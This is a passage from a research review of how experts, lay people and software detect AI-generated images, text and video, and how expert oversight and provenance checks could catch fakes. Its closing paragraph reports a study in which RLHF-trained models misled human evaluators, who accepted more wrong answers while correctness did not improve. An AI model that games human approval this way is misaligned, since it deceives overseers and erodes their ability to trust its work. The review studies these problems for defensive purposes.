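|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72%, 78% | 68%, 73% | 5 to 6 points |
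| Real photographs | 67%, 71% | 61%, 63% | 3 points |
| AI images | 78%, 87% | 77%, 84% | 8 points |

The researchers' signal detection analysis is consistent with the smaller figures. It avoids the problem by averaging over both orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 and c fell by 0.12, a small and non-significant shift towards "fake". The percentages in the table give almost the same changes (+0.38 and −0.11). A 14-point gain on real photographs would have moved c towards "real".

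So the lesson made the analysts better at telling real images from fakes, and it did not lead them to reject more real photographs. The large gain on real photographs, and a 40-point gain on portraits that comes from the same calculation, probably reflect which images happened to be in each set. No group judged the second batch without a lesson, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It probably explains little, because the lay people in *Can You Trust What You See?*, who got no lesson, were no more accurate on their last five images than on their first five.

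Before the lesson, analysts without experience in digital forensics were right 62.7% of the time, and those with some experience about 74%. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 62.7% to analysts who reported such experience, but the false-alarm rates show that it belongs to those with none.) The inexperienced analysts also gained the most, at 9.2 points, compared with 5.4 for analysts with less than a year of experience and 2.0 for those with more than a year. Each group had only about ten people, and a group that scores low partly by chance will tend to score higher when tested again.

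The analysts' general expertise in weighing information gave them no apparent advantage over the public at this task, though some of their experience with forensics may have helped them. In an earlier study based on the larger collection from which these images came, members of the public were correct about 75% of the time. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that the earlier study had 50,444 participants.

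Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so the experiment does not show how long the gain lasts. The images also came from generators available in 2024.

### Lessons about faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a much shorter lesson, which took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces and were told after each whether they were right. Separate groups took the test with and without the lesson. The fakes came from StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator in the study by Miller and colleagues.

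| | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Other people, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Other people, lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Without the five-minute lesson, super-recognisers performed at chance and other people did worse, because they tended to judge the fakes more human than the real faces. The lesson removed both groups' tendency to answer "real". It also raised d′, which measures the ability to tell real from fake, but for ordinary people only to about zero, which is chance. They caught 51% of the fakes, so they must have rejected about half of the real faces as well. The lesson corrected their mistaken idea of what real faces look like but did not give them a usable skill.

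Under the bell-curve model, about half of the extra fakes the super-recognisers caught came from a better ability to tell real from fake, and half from a greater willingness to say "fake". Both groups gained by a similar amount, and Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' advantage rests on something other than rendering faults. If they had already been using those faults, a lesson about them should have helped them less. If this holds for other kinds of expertise, a lesson on artefacts would add to what a specialist already knows.

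The separate groups are a weakness, although the super-recognisers who had the lesson were not simply more talented, since they scored slightly lower than those who did not have it on some of the face tests used to select them. Gray and colleagues did not retest anyone later, but they cite another study in which the benefit of a different lesson lasted at least 20 days.

A second approach teaches people the general look of AI faces. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) built on the finding by Miller and colleagues that AI faces seem more average and less memorable than real ones. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the researchers drew participants' attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.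 The researchers did not tell participants how to use these qualities.

All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants made almost no mistakes. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, and only the best participants came close to 100%, so the group probably started well below chance, like the untrained people in Gray's experiment. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning that a familiar clue meant the opposite of what they had thought. They could learn this quickly because they could already perceive the clue.

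Dawel and colleagues also found that people's confidence matched their accuracy only after training. A control study in which people took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause. This is the best evidence so far that suitable training can correct false confidence as well as mistakes, though the participants were not judging material from their own profession.

The training may not work on fakes from other generators. It used faces from the StyleGAN family, and Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the skill carries over. Participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues rated faces from Adobe Firefly as slightly more distinctive than real ones, so someone who had learned to distrust forgettable faces might accept the Firefly fakes and reject some real photographs.

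Nobody in the medical tests described earlier received a full course of training. The closest anyone came was the tip about blurred colour that helped the nine cardiologists.

### People who write with chatbots

The people with the largest advantage in any of these experiments had not been given a lesson. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether articles were written by people or AI. The human articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and the AI articles had the same titles and subtitles. The first five freelancers judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four did little better than guessing, but the fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, who also did well.

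| | AI articles caught | Human articles called AI | d′ | Mean confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never wrote with chatbots | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones. They mistook any unusual word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and wrongly thought that people make fewer grammatical errors than AI systems do. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

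The five experienced readers then judged 240 more articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had reworded or "humanised" to avoid detection. The majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, but individual readers were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro and none of the 30 that o1-Pro had humanised. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught 80% of its articles but mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI. Three other readers new to Claude caught nearly all of its articles.

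Russell and colleagues gave the readers no feedback during the test, but people who edit a chatbot's drafts know where the text came from. Daily use gives them thousands of labelled examples, the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs. The results for art and music fit this explanation. The best-performing artists in the study by Ha and colleagues had experience identifying AI images, and listeners who knew AI music services had better odds of recognising AI songs.

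Five people are a small sample, and they used chatbots for editing, copywriting and creative writing. They may have been unusually careful readers before that. To separate the effect of chatbot use from that of careful reading, researchers could give one group of editors several months of regular chatbot use and compare them with editors who had none.

Subject expertise without that practice seems to help much less with text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study of 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. It also lists a test in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from expert advice. Waltzer and colleagues found that instructors' experience with ChatGPT made no difference, but they tested people in spring 2023, a few months after its release,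 when few could have had much practice.

A single reader in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) correctly classified 108 (90%) of 120 introductions to scientific papers, half of them written by Claude. The reader mistook six human introductions for AI and six of Claude's for human. In half of the texts, coloured highlights marked the function of each passage, which may have made the task easier or harder than ordinary reading.

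### When the taught signs disappear

Teaching people to spot artefacts helps only while the fakes contain them. Gray and colleagues cite two experiments with morphed passport photographs, which blend two faces so that both people can use the document. Training helped when the images had blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those faults and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin, training had no effect. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a clue can vanish with a software update or a different prompt.

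Hany Farid, one of the best-known specialists in image forensics, has had more practice than any lesson could provide. He co-wrote the experiment on faces that Miller and colleagues reanalysed. In July 2026 he said he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) adds that fakes now get past tools he created.

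*World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos*, by Schaper, quotes Farid, who told The New York Times that he draws lines for the shadows in every image he sees and does the geometry in his head. The method works because lines from points on a shadow through the points that cast it should all meet at the light source. But AI systems have become much better at imitating shadows, faces, plants and the paths of moving objects, and Farid predicted that "within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless."

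This is one expert's impression and forecast, not a test result. Farid also has a company, GetReal Security, that works on detecting fakes, so he has a commercial interest in the view that people can't reliably spot them by eye. But his complaint is about judging by eye, and he still stresses human expertise combined with forensic techniques, according to Kupferschmidt (2026), who profiled him in Science. Measuring shadows on a screen is closer to a laboratory test than to the quick recognition that a radiologist or an editor relies on, and few reviewers could do it for every item.

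Farid also estimates that half of the widely viewed content online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If he is even roughly right, presuming that material is genuine no longer makes sense on social media, though it may still make sense for images from a hospital's own scanner. Someone who views both would need a different criterion for each.

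### Software and people on the same photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* compares lay people with AI models at telling real photographs from fakes, using images like those people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The researchers collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. The researchers did not select the best fakes. 136 adults judged 20 images each, half of them real. Four general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, judged all 1,400 images.

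People were right 64.8% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.8 and no bias toward answering "real" or "fake". The AI models classified every real photograph correctly but missed most of the fakes from the better generators.

| Generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by the AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
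| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

The models erred largely because they called an image fake only when the evidence was very strong. When the researchers used each verdict and its confidence rating to rank the images by how fake they seemed, three of the four models separated fakes from real photographs better than people did. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The models' stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it rated it at 7.

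People made errors that familiarity with real receipts could prevent. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases, warping or uneven alignment, which are normal in receipts printed on thermal paper. An accountant who handles receipts every day might not make that mistake. People already looked closely at the text, so telling them to look harder would not help, and they need to see more real receipts instead.

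Participants also used everyday knowledge to spot some fakes that the models missed. One image showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, but a participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food with fresh tomatoes. This is a small example of the extra-clues theory, since the participant's knowledge of ordinary cooking served as the expertise.

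Three programs built specifically to detect AI images did worse than the general-purpose models. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, another 1.2% and the third 9.2%. The programs date from about 2020 to 2023, and detectors often fail on images from generators unlike those in their training data. Detection software also performed very unevenly on the research figures of Luo and colleagues and on Tordjman's X-rays.

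### Software for video and text

People have beaten detectors at spotting fake video in at least one recent comparison. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) asked people to rate videos on a five-point scale, from definitely computer-generated to definitely filmed. The area under the curve was 0.93 for people, higher than for any detector tested. When people said "fake" they were right 99% of the time, but they caught only 71% of the fakes. The paper gives their d′ as 7.01, which does not fit those percentages. If half of the videos were fake, the percentages imply a d′ of about 3. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because it sets each detector against the average of a group's ratings for each video.

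Detection software has improved most on text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Across more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, also caught 97% and flagged no human-written texts.

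On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. When Russell and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a detector, it caught only 6.7% of the articles that o1-Pro had written and humanised, while their five readers together caught all of them. In early 2025, an editor who used chatbots daily could detect AI text better than most software. An editor working alone would now probably do worse than the best models, at least on text written entirely by AI.

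AI writing is harder to detect when a person supplied the ideas and an AI system wrote or polished the prose. The leading detection models recognised the AI's part in such texts only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of the texts contained very few changed words, so whether the models were wrong depends partly on what should count as AI writing. Teachers face the same question when a student has used a chatbot to tidy up an essay, and a detector can't resolve it.

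Desai and colleagues also found that the models' output can include the passages that led them to classify a text as AI-generated. A teacher could check these passages against the student's earlier work, but a percentage alone is harder to check.

### Combining people and software

People and AI models can correct each other when they make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* found that people's errors correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with those of any single AI model, while the models' errors correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. Adding more models therefore helped little. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

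Most people were right and most of the models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. Someone who always knew which majority to believe would have been right on about 85% of the images, but there is no way to tell from a disagreement alone which majority is right.

The models never called a real photograph fake in this test, so a reviewer could have accepted every "fake" verdict without error and ignored every "real" one. But the test had only 200 real photographs, so the models' true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%. This rule also wouldn't work for every model, since Claude Fable 5 raised many false alarms in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues.

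Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, asked people to judge videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, then showed them the winning program's prediction and let them change their answers. People were more accurate on average after seeing the prediction. But when the program was wrong, its advice often made them less accurate, so some people must have abandoned correct judgments. The program was right on 78% of the 54 videos, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

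Adding a deepfake detector can also make fact-checking software less accurate. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes a system that checks claims about images against outside evidence. It was right 82% of the time on one collection of real and misleading posts, but accuracy fell to 76% when a deepfake detector's verdict was added. The detectors often called manipulated images real, and those answers conflicted with better evidence. A reviewer who has already phoned the source may likewise gain nothing from running the image through a detector.

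People can guard against a program's bad advice by committing to their own judgment before they see the program's. *Beyond AI advice* argues for combining independent judgments in this way and tests the approach partly on data from Groh and colleagues. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses the same videos to test a procedure in which a person and a program judge separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. This takes less time than having three people judge every item, because the second person judges only the disputed ones.

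The gain from such a procedure depends on how skilled the people in it are. If the program is right 78% of the time and everyone's errors are unrelated, people who are right 65% of the time bring the procedure to about 78%, no better than the program alone. With people who are right 75% of the time, as Tordjman's radiologists were after the warning, it reaches about 85%. Specialists could therefore be useful alongside software even when they are slightly less accurate than it is. The calculation assumes unrelated errors, however, and the low correlations in *Can You Trust What You See?* come from lay people looking at everyday objects, not radiologists looking at X-rays.

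## What this means for oversight by expert reviewers

Laws and institutions often address the risks of AI by requiring a qualified person to approve the result. Whether that person also protects against AI fakes depends on what they are required to judge and how often they encounter a fake.

### What the rules ask a reviewer to judge

The European Union's AI Act puts the idea into law for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in medicine, education and policing. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary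 competence, training and authority.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. A program that helps to read X-rays is normally a medical device, so the later date would usually apply to it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay was due to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that were not ready in time.

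Even once they apply, the two articles concern the AI system that the person oversees and don't require anybody to check whether the material fed into it is authentic. A radiologist could follow them faithfully and still, along with the software, diagnose a tumour that a forger had added. Another article requires manufacturers, rather than reviewers, to protect AI systems against manipulated inputs, which might cover some fakes.

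Peer review and clinical sign-off have a similar gap. Journals ask referees whether the methods are sound and the data support the conclusions, and referees mostly assume the data exist. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for interpreting the scan correctly, and the scan's presence in the hospital's archive under the patient's name serves as proof that it is real. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* separates three checks in medicine: whether a claim is accurate, whether the evidence behind it is intact, and whether the source is who it appears to be.

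Judges, by contrast, have to rule on authenticity, though the standard in American federal courts is low. Under Rule 901, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who knows the voice or the scene is usually enough.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has worked on two proposals. Draft Rule 707 concerns the reliability of output known to come from an AI system. Draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected fakes. Anyone alleging that an item was fabricated by AI would first have to present enough evidence that a reasonable person could agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would no longer ordinarily be enough at that stage,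 because such a witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek public comment on either draft and to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting. It wants to keep a version of 901(c) ready in case courts need it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the autumn meeting, held on 15 October, where Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that science would ever provide a way to detect AI images. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, whose date is unclear, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

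The committee is waiting mainly because few judges have encountered the problem. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). But the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which a federal court indicted someone on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. The fabrication became public only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

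Earlier reader studies left out judges, but Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier included them, along with lawyers and law students, among 1,783 adults who each classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training gave no advantage. They accepted too many fake images and recordings and rejected too much genuine video and text. They were also most confident about the type of material they judged worst. The abstract doesn't give separate scores for judges or say how many took part, so the evidence is stronger for legally trained people as a group than for judges.

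The three researchers want challenges to succeed more easily than under the committee's draft, requiring only that the opponent point to a specific reason for suspicion. Under either version, someone has to become suspicious first. In a trial, the opposing side has a motive to look for fakes and often knows the facts, as did the lawyers who found the invented quotations. A journal's referee or a hospital's radiologist has no opponent to do this checking.

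| Setting | What the reviewer mainly judges | Is authenticity part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether an AI system is working properly and its output should stand | Not for the material fed into it |
| Peer review | Whether the methods and data support the conclusions | Rarely, and mostly as a task for editorial staff |
| Clinical sign-off | What the scan shows | Assumed from the hospital's records |
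| US federal courts | Whether evidence is admissible | Yes, but the bar is low unless draft Rule 901(c) is adopted |

### When fakes are rare

Wang's radiologists had a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4% on a test set in which four in five images were fake. If a reviewer with the same rates checked 10,000 scans, of which 1% were fake, they would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 752 of the 9,900 genuine scans. Only 45 of the roughly 797 flagged scans, or about 6%, would be fake.

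In general, the share of flags that are right is

sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the prevalence. The table applies the same reviewer's rates to other mixes.

| Fakes among 10,000 items | Caught | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right | Fakes among the items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 4 or 5 | 759 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 100 (1%) | 45 | 752 | 6% | 0.6% |
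| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 684 | 40% | 6% |
| 8,000 (80%) | 3,600 | 152 | 96% | 70% |

Nobody has measured how common AI fakes are among hospital scans or journal figures, so we don't know which row applies. If the second row applies, a flag is far too weak to justify an accusation, because about 94 out of 100 flags would fall on honest people. Flags would still help reviewers decide what to check, since the 797 flagged scans contain 45 fakes, while 797 scans picked at random would contain about eight. If each check took five minutes, reviewers would need about an hour and a half for each fake they found.

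A reviewer's approval adds even less information than a flag. It lowers the chance that a scan is fake only from 1% to 0.6%.

Telling reviewers to flag only what they are sure about doesn't solve the problem. Wang's readers had a d′ of about 1.3. At 1% prevalence, the bell-curve model predicts that a reviewer with that d′ who is cautious enough for half of their flags to be right would catch only about one fake in 200. The model is least trustworthy at such extremes, but when fakes are this rare, no cut-off would let a reviewer with this much skill catch many of them without most of the flags being wrong.

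Rarity may also change how people search. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools among pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely vanished when people could correct a hasty answer, suggesting that some of the misses happened because people pressed the wrong key.

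However, slips don't seem to explain the result for professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced the effect mainly to the criterion. When targets are rare, people become more inclined to answer "nothing there", so both their hits and their false alarms fall. If such a shift halved the false-alarm rate of Wang's radiologists and left their d′ unchanged, they would catch about 32 of the 100 fakes instead of 45, and about 8% of their flags would be right. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI fakes. Unlike a cluttered picture with a tool in it, a wholly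 generated image may have no single spot to find.

### What a second reader adds

Under Article 14, when AI identifies someone at a distance by their face or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Hospitals also use two readers for some scans, and journals normally use two or more referees.

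If each of two readers misses a share q of the fakes, both miss the same fake with probability

q² + κq(1 − q)

where κ (kappa) measures how much the readers agree beyond what chance would produce. At κ = 0, their misses are unrelated and the formula reduces to q². At κ = 1, they always give the same answer, the formula reduces to q, and the second reader adds nothing.

Wang's radiologists missed 66% of the fakes that started from a real radiograph, so one reader would catch 34%. Two readers who agree only slightly (κ = 0.129) would both miss about 46%, so the pair would catch 54%. If they agreed more (κ = 0.5), the pair would catch 45%.

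Two readers catch more fakes than one, but they also raise more false alarms. The next table applies the same κ to the genuine scans, again with 100 fakes among 10,000.

| Rule for flagging a scan | Fakes caught | Genuine scans flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it | 34 | 752 | 4% |
| Either of two readers flags it | 54 | about 1,360 | 4% |
| Both readers flag it | 14 | about 150 | 9% |

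An institution worried mainly about missing fakes would choose the second rule, but that rule makes sense only if somebody can check about 1,400 scans without spending much time or money. An institution worried mainly about false accusations would choose the third.

The gain from a second reader depends mostly on why the first one missed the fake. A colleague may well catch a fake that the first reader missed through a lapse, but will also miss one that contains nothing a person trained in the field can see. All three leading vitiligo specialists passed the same photograph, so the third was no more help than the first. A second reader with a different background, such as a forensic analyst, is likely to add more than one from the same department. Showing the second reader the first one's verdict would tend to raise κ and waste part of the effort.

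### Warnings, planted fakes and separate checks

The easiest way to improve a review is to tell people to expect fakes. A warning helped the radiologists in Tordjman's study a lot, but it barely helped those in Mirsky's experiment spot scans from which cancers had been removed. Warnings also make reviewers doubt genuine work, as some markers in British business schools did. A permanent warning may lose its effect, since a reviewer who sees no confirmed fake for months has little reason to keep looking. Warnings probably work best when they apply to a particular batch and give a reason, such as a run of submissions from a company known to sell fake papers.

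Planting known fakes in the ordinary workload deals with the fading. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they reacted correctly. Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible threshold for reporting a target through long stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Planting fakes also gives reviewers the feedback that, on Kahneman and Klein's account, they need to acquire the skill at all.

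Unlike a warning, adding known fakes to reviewers' work also shows the institution how good its reviewers are at catching them. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, 1% of them fake, and adds 200 known fakes. The workload grows by 2%, and the share of fakes rises to about 3%. If the radiologists catch 90 of the 200, the hospital knows that they catch about 45% of such fakes, give or take seven points.

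The result holds only for the kind of fake planted, and an attacker may use a better generator. A hospital would have to make sure that no planted scan delayed a patient's care or stayed in anyone's record. A journal that planted a fake paper would take up several hours of each referee's unpaid time, though single figures would take far less. Consent is easier to get than in the secret tests at Reading and ETH, because an institution can tell its staff that it plants fakes without saying which items they are.

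A third design has someone other than the subject expert judge authenticity. Two cases offer some support for this. At KnowBe4, recruiters accepted the false applicant but the security team caught him, and frequent chatbot users recognised AI articles almost without fail. Some checking of scientific images already works this way. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates research misconduct, uses two programs, ImageTwin and Proofig, to find reused or duplicated images, but she says in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that both "have trouble" with AI images.

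Separate checkers have to be paid, and they lack the subject knowledge that specialists used to spot some of the fakes in the art and histology tests. Specialists would also need a simple way to pass vague doubts on to the checkers. Without one, a radiologist who sees an oddly smooth bone might assume that someone else had dealt with it.

### Evidence from outside the item

All the designs described so far rely on somebody seeing a flaw, so they will weaken as fakes improve. Other designs require evidence from outside the fake itself.

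Luo and colleagues propose a three-step process for journals. At submission, authors would supply original, uncropped images, such as the full length of a western blot or time-stamped photographs of tumours. Editorial staff would then check the files' metadata and flag any files whose metadata had been removed. Finally, referees would look for biological inconsistencies instead of visual glitches, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows at an impossible rate.

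Luo and colleagues did not test this process. Their reviewers were free to look for biological inconsistencies in the experiment and still performed at chance, so the third step probably depends on the first. A cropped blot may show only a few bands, whereas the full membrane usually shows size markers and neighbouring proteins that must all be consistent with each other. A forger can also generate a full membrane, but that takes more work and creates more chances for a mistake. A raw file straight from the instrument would be harder to fake than an image of the membrane. The process also burdens honest authors, particularly those who no longer have files from an experiment done years ago.

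Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist quoted by Times Higher Education, also thinks journals should verify where an image came from instead of running the published version through a detector. A camera image may be genuine except for one small region that an AI tool filled in, so "Is it AI?" may have no clear answer. AI use is also not the same as fraud, since an author can openly draw a diagram with AI or mislead readers with an ordinary photo editor.

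Signed provenance records make such verification automatic. The best-known format, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash along with facts such as the time, the device and any edits. The recipient checks the signature with a matching public key and recomputes the hash. If somebody has altered the image since it was signed, the new hash won't match the signed one. If the scanner had signed its scans, this check would have exposed the edits that Mirsky and colleagues made between the scanner and the archive.

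A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. A signing camera will also sign a photograph of a fake on a screen, and keys can leak.

The larger weakness is that a missing record often reveals little. Suppose again that 1% of the files are fake and that no fake carries a valid record. If 20% of genuine files carry one, a file without a record has a 1.2% chance of being fake, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from the missing record. If 99% of genuine files carry one, the chance is about 50%. Provenance records are therefore most useful in closed systems, such as a hospital that buys all its own scanners. In a court that receives videos from people's old phones, far fewer than 99% of genuine files will carry a record. Brinsa worries that, as visual inspection fails, courts will depend on whoever holds a file's history,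 which would put people without such records at a disadvantage.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required makers of new AI generators to put machine-readable marks on the output, and the same duty has applied to older generators since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin. A mark can confirm that an item is AI-made, but its absence is weak evidence that the item is authentic, because a forger can pick a generator that adds none. Anderson told the committee that each company uses its own watermarking system, so reviewers have no single way to check for all of them.

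Call-backs are the simplest outside check, and one would have stopped the Arup payments. The reviewer contacts the supposed source through a channel that the sender did not supply. This exposes an impostor, but not a real source who lies, such as the Texas informant. A call takes a few minutes. If it costs $10 in staff time and would always expose a fraud, it is worth making before a $1 million payment whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 100,000. Few companies could honestly claim a lower risk. The main difficulty is social, because an employee must insist on a call that a supposed superior has described as unnecessary. Requiring a call before every large payment removes that awkwardness.

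| Design | Evidence that it helps | Main cost | Would it work against a flawless fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning reviewers | Large gain on generated X-rays, small on removed cancers | More genuine items doubted | No |
| Planting known fakes | Indirect, from visual search experiments | Extra work, risk of contaminating records | No |
| Separate authenticity checkers | Indirect, from people with practice on AI output | Salaries | Only if they use outside evidence |
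| Raw-data demands | No direct test | Work for honest authors | Partly, because the forger must fake more |
| Signed provenance records | Sound in principle, little field evidence | Equipment and wide adoption | Yes, where nearly all genuine files carry them |
| Call-backs | Would have stopped several known frauds | Minutes per item | Yes, if the sender is an impostor |

The last column does not rank the designs by merit. No one has compared them directly, and a call-back does not help with a western blot that its author forged.

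### Why keep the expert

Subject experts can still help judge authenticity, because evidence from outside the item needs interpreting and they are trained to do that. Daniel Capra, the professor who drafts for the evidence committee, has listed eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fabrication in court, including odd timestamps, a missing original file and independent evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the item itself. Only somebody who understands the other evidence can recognise that a recording contradicts it.

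The same is true in medicine. A fake chest X-ray filed under a real patient's name has to match that patient's earlier scans, including details such as an old rib fracture or a surgical clip. It also has to match the patient's blood tests and symptoms, and a fake showing a collapsed lung may not fit a patient who is breathing comfortably. A radiologist or treating doctor can notice these mismatches without spotting any artefact in the image, and a better generator would not help a forger who didn't know about the clip.

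Reader studies have mostly shown each item alone, so they may underestimate what specialists contribute at work, where they can compare a scan with a patient's history. Context can also mislead, as the patient details given to Wang's readers may have done. An experiment could settle whether context helps by giving radiologists fakes with and without a patient's earlier scans. Until then, the strongest case for expert review rests on plausible reasoning and on incidents such as the false court orders, where people who knew the case found the errors.

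### Experts who approve AI-written answers and code

Experts increasingly review work that they know an AI system produced, such as a draft diagnosis or a piece of software. This work is not a fake in the sense used here, because nobody presents it as authentic. The reviewer has to judge whether it is correct. Judging correctness and detecting fakes share a weakness, though, if experts can mistake a convincing appearance for correctness or authenticity.

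*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were right, using answers from before and after the model had this training. The training did not make the models better at either task, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

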